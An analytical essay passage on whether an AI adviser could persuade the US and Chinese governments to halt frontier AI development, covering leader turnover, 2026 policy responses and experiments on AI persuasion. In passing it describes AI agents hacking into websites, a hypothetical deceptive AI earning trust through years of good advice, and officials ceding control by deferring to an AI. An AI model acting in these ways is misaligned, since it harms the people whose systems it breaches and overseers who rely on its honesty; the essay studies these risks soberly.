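The hawk's advantage also matters only if someone first persuades the hawk. Suppose an adviser has a 5 per cent chance of convincing a hawkish president to seek a halt, and the president would then have an 80 per cent chance of winning the country's support. The overall chance is 4 per cent. If a dovish president were 30 per cent likely to be convinced and 40 per cent likely to win the country's support, the overall chance would be 12 per cent. With these invented figures for winning support, the hawk would be the better prospect only if he were more than half as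 likely to be convinced as the dove.

### Waiting for two governments to change

Turnover can look like the more promising route, because leaders are replaced whether or not anyone persuades them. But a mutual halt needs a change in both countries. Suppose that each year a state has a 20 per cent chance of getting a new leader, and that a new leader has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a halt. The chance of a change to a leader who favours halting is then 6 per cent a year. Over three years, it is

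1 − 0.94³ ≈ 17 per cent.

If the two states change independently, the chance that both do so within three years is about 3 per cent.

Even this is too optimistic, because the first state may have changed back by the time the second is ready. If every new leader has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a halt, a leader who favours a halt has a 14 per cent chance each year of being replaced by one who doesn't. The table allows for this, and also covers the case where new leaders are twice as likely to favour a halt. Both states start with leaders who oppose a halt.

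| Chance that a new leader favours a halt | After | Both states have had such a leader | Both have one at the same time, in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 years | 3% | 2% |
| 30% | 10 years | 21% | 7% |
| 60% | 3 years | 10% | 9% |
| 60% | 10 years | 52% | 29% |

If each successor has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a halt, the last column never rises above 9 per cent, however long the two states wait. Doubling the chance that a successor favours a halt roughly quadruples the chance that both governments favour one together, so persuading possible successors in both countries would help a great deal.

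The figures are illustrative, and real changes of leader are less regular. The American constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so a new president should take office in January 2029 at the latest. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and has no obvious successor. The assumption that the two successions are independent may also be wrong. A serious AI accident could make successors in both countries more cautious, but a hawkish leader in one country can help hawks to power in the other.

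### What a successor can undo

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that, among other things, required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The order was mild and did not slow anyone down much. Trump's party promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal it, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

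A new president could revoke the executive order that required AI safety reporting without refuting the case for it, because revoking an order takes only a signature, just as issuing one does. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, lasted 30 years and through several changes of the president's party. Leeds and Mattes expect democracies to be consistent in foreign policy, but AI safety reporting was a domestic rule on which the parties disagreed, so it had less protection. An adviser who persuades a president near the end of a term should therefore press for a law or a treaty, even though either would take longer.

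The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of those in the Senate, but left the president in office. A new majority in either chamber can hold hearings, demand documents from AI companies and refuse to fund programmes. It can pass a bill on AI safety, but the president can veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, where it needs a two-thirds vote. Divided government adds what Tsebelis calls a veto player, which makes it harder to pass either a halt or a crash programme.

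China's leaders are unlikely to see the result as a change of strategy. Yun Sun, director of the China programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told the American broadcaster VOA that she did not expect major changes in China's assessment of the United States. Congress could complicate the administration's policy, she said, but Trump's preferences and White House decisions would still count. She expected Beijing to face more, though "not unlimited", uncertainty. Congress might also press the White House over Taiwan, trade, Chinese investment and human rights, which could make it harder to reach any agreement with Beijing, including one on AI.

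### Persuading the people who come next

A middle course between converting the incumbent and waiting for a replacement is to persuade likely successors and their future advisers. They are easier to reach than a head of government, and many have not yet committed themselves. Gorbachev's advisers had worked out much of what became his foreign policy before he took power in 1985. One of them, Aleksandr Yakovlev, was ambassador to Canada when he and Gorbachev talked at length there in 1983.

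In the United States, an adviser could brief presidential candidates of both parties, governors, senators and the officials who move between research institutes and government. An openly available AI could do this at little cost, and it would need to brief every serious candidate, since nobody knows who will win. It would have to limit itself to informing them, because helping a candidate who agreed with it to win would be election interference. A foreign government would treat an AI that tried this in its own country as a weapon.

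China is a harder case because outsiders don't know who will succeed Xi, and potential successors have good reason not to stand out. A Chinese official who became known for sharing an American AI's views would probably harm his career, much as Bohr's wish to consult Moscow made him look like a security risk. Persuasion is more likely to work through Chinese scientists and policy advisers, who can present the arguments as their own.

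A leader persuaded before taking office may not keep that conviction once there. Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. Military officers, diplomats and members of Congress resisted, and new intelligence estimates put the North Korean army at a larger size than officials had thought. He suspended the withdrawal in 1979. A president who took office intending to halt AI development would receive classified briefings on China in the first week, from agencies whose programmes the halt would end. An adviser might do more good by preparing the candidate for those briefings than by repeating the case for a halt.

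The middle course also takes time. An adviser who in 2026 persuaded several possible candidates for the 2028 US presidential election would have to wait until January 2029 for one of them to take office, and would still need a change in Beijing. If superintelligence were more than ten years away, this might be the best use of an adviser's effort. If it were two or three years away, the decisions would fall mostly to Trump, Xi and the people already around them.

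## How governments have answered warnings about AI

Nixon ended the American germ warfare programme with a single decision. No government has done the same with AI, but several have taken smaller steps in response to warnings. These steps are easiest to compare by how much they constrain developers. A declaration binds no one. Talks commit officials to meet, and a reporting channel commits a government to pass on bad news. Binding rules force developers to do things they might otherwise skip, and a halt forces them to stop.

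### Before September 2026

The warnings of 2023 led to the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration and one binding American rule, a reporting requirement that Biden imposed by executive order and Trump later rescinded. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act does not limit how capable a model can be.

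Trump's administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, the strongest of the ordinary regulatory tools. His Executive Order 14409 excludes it but includes some measures against national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, explained the reasoning behind this approach. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026), an article that strongly favours him, collects his statements. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of fearmongering to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to shut out competitors. In August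 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, comparing it to the queues at an American driving licence office and adding, "China's gonna win if we do this."

### The September appeal

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 was harder to dismiss as one company's tactic, because the heads of rival companies agreed that the pace of AI development was a problem. Within two days, Trump said in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

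In *AI Bill* (2026), from the British culture magazine Stanisland Magazine, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also criticizes Amodei's essay, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Amodei has argued that democracies must stay ahead of China, so Beijing had reason to read his warning as part of the competition. Officials in both capitals accused Amodei of spreading fear, but for nearly opposite reasons.

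Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies endorsed the bill.

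The bill never left committee. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Many Democrats would not vote for the bill, but even if they all did, supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump.

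In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises the essay. He proposed laws that would let the government block unsafe models, and perhaps make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A government that followed his advice completely would adopt binding rules and keep developing more capable AI.

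### The White House accord

Instead of imposing binding rules, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies on 29 September under which the companies will police themselves. They promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

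The accord now has deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. By that second date, the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. An outsider could check some of these commitments, but a company that missed them would face no legal penalty, and none of them requires a company to delay or abandon a model.

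Days after the signing, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence will lead it, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. According to iDNES.cz, it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America the world leader in AI. It is probably the same task force that met the companies in December. If so, the officials responsible for keeping America ahead are also supervising the safety accord.

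The force's name follows an order Trump signed on 29 September, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). American officials now use "SI" to mean AI in general, including today's chatbots. A promise to manage the risks of SI is therefore not a promise about superintelligence in the sense that worries Amodei or Sanders.

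### Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington that same month. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their officials had already been discussing guardrails in private, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

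The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with another meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. He adds that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough, though they valued the new working groups.

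A channel like this could still build some trust, because regular reports of accidents would give each side evidence of how the other sees the danger, though either side could easily fake or withhold them. On 10 November Bessent described plans to discuss pre-release testing of advanced models, human control and incident reporting, but VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. The two leaders were due to settle its details at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

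Bessent described the result of the Shenzhen talks differently. He told the American broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should cooperate to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which is broader and vaguer.

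The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, since it applies to any major military action. It is also easier to evade, because its scope depends on what counts as major, and an officer's approval of a machine's recommendation in a few seconds would arguably count as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. The understanding doesn't oblige Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, to cancel the Autonomous Warfare Command he had announced on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones.

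It has even less effect on companies that build AI. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States had to stay ahead. His reason, reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), was that Chinese models were already carrying out dangerous cyberattacks and the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. He was using a warning about AI to argue for building more of it. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

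### Britain agrees with the warning

Britain is a useful comparison because its government is not trying to beat China to superintelligence. Its MPs have also heard the case against superintelligence more often than most legislators. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called the proposed bill the wrong approach. An official update on AI policy that month listed no bill on the most advanced systems. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers in October as struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

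Pressure then came from inside Parliament, where the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee wants a new regulator with power to pause dangerous training and prohibit the release of a model. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that companies set their own safety thresholds and judge whether they have met them. The government's AI Security Institute, despite its expertise, can test models only if the companies cooperate.

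By 30 November Burnham was warning MPs that the world had reached an AI tipping point. He said the institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that AI building its own successors had "come a lot closer in recent months". He plans to make this the main subject of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, and wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

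Burnham seems to believe the warning, but as of early December his government has not passed a law in response. He may reasonably think that British rules would achieve little while the leading companies are mostly American and Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain also hopes to profit from AI, which the committee calculated could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

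| Response | How it constrains development | State of play in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary promises | First deadlines at the end of December and January |
| US–China dialogue | Talks | Under way |
| US–China incident channel | Reporting | Agreed, but not clearly in use |
| Shenzhen understanding | Words, about armed forces | Not in any written statement |
| American rule on renting chips abroad | Binding, but aimed at Chinese developers | Issued on 16 November |
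| British regulator able to pause training | Would be binding | Proposed by a committee |
| Manchester compact | Unknown | Planned for November 2027 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Would be a halt for the most advanced systems | Sponsor plans to revive it in January |

The only new binding rule in the table limits the rival's AI development. At home, Washington has been making it easier to build. On 3 December, Trump signed a law to speed up approval of energy and infrastructure projects. His officials say it will allow more data centres, according to the Associated Press article *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

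### Do officials lack information or will?

The letter to Burnham came from ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence. In February 2026 the group reported that it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 of them had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, believes that a lack of information holds officials back more than resistance to persuasion does. If he is right, many of them would support action once someone explained the danger to them, and an AI adviser could brief thousands.

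A success rate of nearly three in four is high, but it is hard to know how much of it the briefings caused. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more worried than those who decline. ControlAI also had no comparison group, unlike the Brazilian experiment with tax letters. If its briefings had the same 10-point effect as the session for mayors, about 15 of the 112 lawmakers gave their support because of the briefings. The number could easily be much higher, because superintelligence was newer to the lawmakers than tax collection was to mayors.

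Parliamentarians also risk less by backing a campaign than by voting against their party. The 112 supporters are about 8 per cent of the two Houses, and a British government with a majority can usually ignore them. Miotti's view could be correct about backbenchers without applying to ministers, who hear more from the Treasury and the companies.

Others think the obstacle is political will. Scher and colleagues consider their treaty technically sufficient, which leaves governments' unwillingness to adopt it as the main problem. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers would need before they acted. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who once told Congress how much China was spending on AI, had just published an essay doubting that people could keep control of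 a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

A lack of "political will" can mean either difficulty acting on a warning or disagreement with it. Burnham appears to accept the warning but does not yet have the law, allies or parliamentary time to act on it. He might respond to a plan that made action easier. Sacks has heard the arguments and rejects them because he thinks the evidence is weak and suspects the people presenting it. Another briefing from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that November, would only confirm his suspicion. Independent test results might do more, if he trusted whoever ran the tests.

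Sceptics also doubt that the public is asking for what Sanders and Ansari propose. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that American communities voted on about 45 data centre measures in the November elections and passed about 33 that restricted the centres. The voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and overloaded infrastructure rather than losing control of AI.

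### What moved governments

The argument that people could lose control of superintelligence was much the same in 2023 as in 2026, so it can't by itself explain why Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. Security incidents explain the timing better. Daily Sabah describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar cases. The measures governments adopted fit these events closely, since the channel with China is for incidents and the internal controls in the White House accord are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". In London, a cyberattack that had crippled the benefits department gave Burnham a fresh example, although investigators hadn't established who was responsible.

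Some of the AI incidents were already public when Trump dismissed guardrails in mid-September. They seem to have made officials willing to exchange information and companies willing to promise more supervision, without changing the president's view of the race. After an incident, people also tend to ask for protection against a repeat, as they ask for better locks and faster alarms after a break-in. Persuading them to halt AI development takes a further argument.

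Voters probably had some influence too. On 24 September, Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, but after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In between, his party lost both chambers of Congress, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The accord and the dialogue came before the election, so the result can't have caused them, but fear of it might have. So far, voters have received a response to their complaints about bills in the December permitting law, which requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they need or to generate their own. Trump's new name for the technology is also partly an attempt to improve its image, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

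Trade interests better explain where the concessions stopped. Asked about regulation after Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Every measure he has accepted at home easily meets that condition, but a halt would not. Trade interests can even outweigh the rivalry with China. By May 2026 his Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet been shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. In November, after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, politicians in both parties demanded tighter controls on chip sales, and Bessent promised to tighten them. By then Chinese companies were ordering few H200s anyway because China was trying to build its own chips, as he noted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions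 should involve humans, Bessent says*.

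## Whether a far more persuasive AI would escape these limits

The scientists whose warnings failed had little time with the leaders they hoped to persuade. Bohr had one bad meeting with Churchill, and Sakharov got his answer at a dinner. Supporters of AI persuasion can fairly argue that these failures don't show what a far more capable adviser with unlimited time could do. Researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI is, but they have tested it on the public, not on ministers.

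### What AI persuaders have achieved

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults online, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. On average, the conversations shifted agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, about 40 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

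The most persuasive models generally made the most factual claims in a conversation. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, increased persuasion by less than one point. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims, but telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. An adviser might therefore lose little persuasiveness by being honest.

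A voter's choice of president is probably harder to influence than an opinion on policy. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might differ in a real campaign.

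None of this showed whether AI could out-persuade a skilled human. In June 2026 a team from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities released a preprint on that question, since revised, titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI models and people competed by text message to change the minds of volunteers, who did not know which they were talking to. The human persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after two coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

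| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI beat the debaters by writing more. It sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

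The researchers also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation, each volunteer could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects mostly faded. The team surveyed the volunteers again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

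### Changing opinions and changing conduct

The volunteers had almost nothing to lose by changing their minds. They were paid to discuss policies they would not have to carry out, and in the donation test they could give away at most one pound, which they had just been given. A president who halted AI development would risk his country's position, his donors' money and his own reputation.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that required slightly more of participants. AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, people who had talked with the AI about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked with it about something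 neutral. The effect was much weaker when the act took effort. Asked to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, participants made about two extra clicks, and that result depended on one petition out of eight.

Of the methods the AI used, supplying information about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest extra signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Passing a law is much harder than signing a petition, but if officials behave similarly, an AI might do more by helping a leader like Burnham to act than by arguing with a sceptic like Sacks.

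### What greater skill would change

More skill would probably help most in changing what officials believe. Officials who doubt the danger usually have specific doubts, and a patient adviser who knew all the research could answer each one. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with a human. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), and senior officials have staff to check what they hear. Skill at argument also doesn't raise the Bayesian limit on how far evidence can be expected to move someone. A more capable AI might do better by designing experiments that produced new evidence.

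An adviser can correct a government's beliefs about its payoffs, but an inventive one might also propose a deal that changes the payoffs, which would not be persuasion. Suppose C is 8 in the two-state game, so each side gains 0.1 by racing alone while the other halts. Any benefit worth more than 0.1, provided to each side only while both halt, would turn this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. It might be a joint programme in medicine, or shared access to profitable AI systems that are already safe. At C = 5 the benefit would have to exceed 0.4, which would be hard to achieve with a medical programme. Human diplomats look for such terms too, but they can't examine thousands of possible packages in an afternoon.

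No amount of eloquence can show a government what its rival is doing in secret. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will keep to a halt, and a brilliant adviser tells it that the rival is honest. If the adviser could argue this convincingly for every honest rival and for nine cheats in ten, Bayes's rule raises the government's confidence only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22 per cent.

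The better an adviser is at making any case sound right, the less a government should treat being persuaded as evidence that the case is true. A government that knew the adviser was honest could set this concern aside, but it would still have to ask how the adviser had learned what it claimed.

An AI could help answer that question by analyzing the data on chips and electricity that inspectors would collect. Two governments could also let the same AI inspect their secret laboratories and report only whether each was keeping the agreement, so that neither learned the other's secrets. Both would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI, and it could not report on a laboratory it had not been shown. The AI's persuasiveness would matter only in getting the governments to agree to the inspections.

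An AI could reach more veto players than a human adviser, who can prepare only one minister at a time. It could talk to every senator, general and laboratory head in the same week and answer each one's objections. If five independent bodies must agree to a halt, raising each one's chance of agreeing from 70 to 90 per cent raises the chance of a halt from 17 to 59 per cent. That is a larger gain than certain success with the leader alone would bring. But better facts alone wouldn't win over people who stand to lose money or authority.

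Time may be the hardest obstacle. An AI could draft a treaty overnight, but the Senate would still have to vote on it and governments would have to set up an inspectorate. An AI persuasive enough to get them to do this might not exist until shortly before the systems it was warning against. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, an equally persuasive AI could also soon be arguing the opposite case.

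### An adviser that leaders rely on

An AI might not need brilliant arguments if officials already trusted it, and some people who worry about AI expect its influence to grow this way. A minister's AI might have drafted her briefings for two years, caught errors her staff missed and correctly forecast a budget overrun she had dismissed. She would then have good reason to listen when it advised her on something she couldn't check. Her staff and her party's researchers would use the same system, so their advice would seem to confirm the AI's. Colleagues who refused to use it would work more slowly and lose influence.

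Governments are already adopting AI tools. In January 2026 Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's networks. In Britain, police advising on whether to ban Israeli fans from a football match cited an earlier match that an AI had made up. The police believed in the match because they trusted the tool and didn't check the result, not because anyone had persuaded them. Outsiders then exposed the mistake, and the chief constable left his post.

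Others compare AI to the technical advisers that governments have always had. Generals and scientists often exaggerate the threats in their own fields, and some lean towards one party. Ministers sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little, but democracies have survived. On this view, an AI adviser would have real influence within similar limits, unless events moved so fast or became so complicated that ministers could no longer follow its reasoning and had to defer to it on almost everything. That would be a serious problem, but it would be caused by the AI's competence rather than by persuasion.

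The two sides disagree mainly about how much officials will still think for themselves. Those who expect more influence reply that human advisers had limited influence because each reached only a few people and the minister still weighed their advice against other sources. An AI that summarised all the other sources would weaken that check.

On whether to halt AI development, an AI adviser seems more like a human adviser, at least until officials defer to it on nearly everything. A government adopts an AI adviser because it helps with what the government already wants, and the adviser earns its reputation on questions that officials can check. Advice to halt goes against the government's aims and can't be checked in advance. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, a better record than any AI adviser has today, but Truman still rejected his committee's advice against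 developing the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to that weapon was one of the charges.

A good record is also limited evidence of good intentions. A deceptive AI could give years of excellent advice to gain trust, just as a hostile state cooperates while the stakes are low. A careful government would therefore be most suspicious of advice on its most important decisions.

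If officials came to defer to a trusted AI on nearly everything, it could probably get that country to halt AI development. But by then the government would already have given an AI much of the control that the halt was meant to preserve.

### How governments could resist

The simplest defence is a warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that an AI may present information selectively if someone instructs it to persuade. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half, and also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The paper has not been through peer review, but DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found a similar effect. They told some Americans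 that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief about economics. The strongest version of the message reduced the correction's effect by 28 per cent. The people who were warned stayed engaged, writing more and arguing harder.

Both warnings were short and left much of the effect in place. An official would hear much stronger warnings from security officers and from colleagues who opposed a halt.

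People who are suspicious of an AI may also reject its good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the AI was told to be truthful and defended positions that most academic economists hold, so the warning made people more likely to keep their mistaken views. The warning also lowered support for politicians who use AI to research policy, so a leader who openly took an AI's advice on halting could lose votes.

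Distrust of a foreign AI may do little to stop it from persuading people. In Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, 403 Americans debated a chatbot that they believed was either American or Chinese, though both were the same OpenAI model. Participants initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions less, but it changed their minds just as much. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid. A general might react differently to a Chinese system's view of American weapons.

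Governments can decide which AI systems their officials use, so they don't have to rely on each official's scepticism. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices early in 2025. Trump went further with an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which concerns the opinions an AI expresses rather than where it comes from. An administration that rejects AI systems for leaning left could also reject one that kept recommending a halt to AI development. An AI that a leader hadn't chosen to consult would also have to get past the leader's aides.

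Developers could also decide which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their paper on the contest with debaters. A company whose investors expect a more capable model every few months would have to let its product tell the president to stop the company's main work. Some companies might allow this, but others could offer the White House an AI adviser that took a different view.

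A government could also ask rival advisers to argue in front of it. If both were equally skilled, their skill might cancel out and leave the official to judge the evidence. That would improve the decision but remove the advantage that supporters of AI persuasion expect. The experiments tested one persuader at a time, so they don't show whether listeners who hear both sides would favor the truth, the quicker talker or the view they started with.

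### Whether people underestimate superhuman ability

The best reason to doubt all these limits is that people are poor judges of abilities greater than their own. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat him at chess, but he would need a grandmaster's skill to predict how. An official or scholar who explains why no argument could bring about a halt has considered only the arguments and deals that people have thought of.

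Past results call for some caution in predicting the limits of AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 project whose AI could not match professional debaters. By 2026, ordinary commercial models were beating world champions, and none of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI. Coaching didn't close the gap. The models won mainly by writing faster. A system that also understood its listener better than the debaters did would have a further advantage, which nobody has measured.

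Fourteen minutes of text is also a weak test of how much one mind can influence another. People fall in love against their better judgment, join cults and abandon the politics they grew up with, usually over months and with someone they trust. Every historical case involved human persuaders with a few hours of access. Nobody has seen a leader spend a year with an adviser that never tired, remembered everything and could invent a new way to verify a treaty when the old ones failed.

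This argument is strong on an AI's ability to change beliefs and find deals, but the comparison with chess fails when a government has to decide whether to trust its rival. A grandmaster can win through skill because the whole board is visible. A government considering a halt can't see what its rival is doing, and without access to the rival's laboratories, even the most intelligent adviser would be guessing, though perhaps very well.

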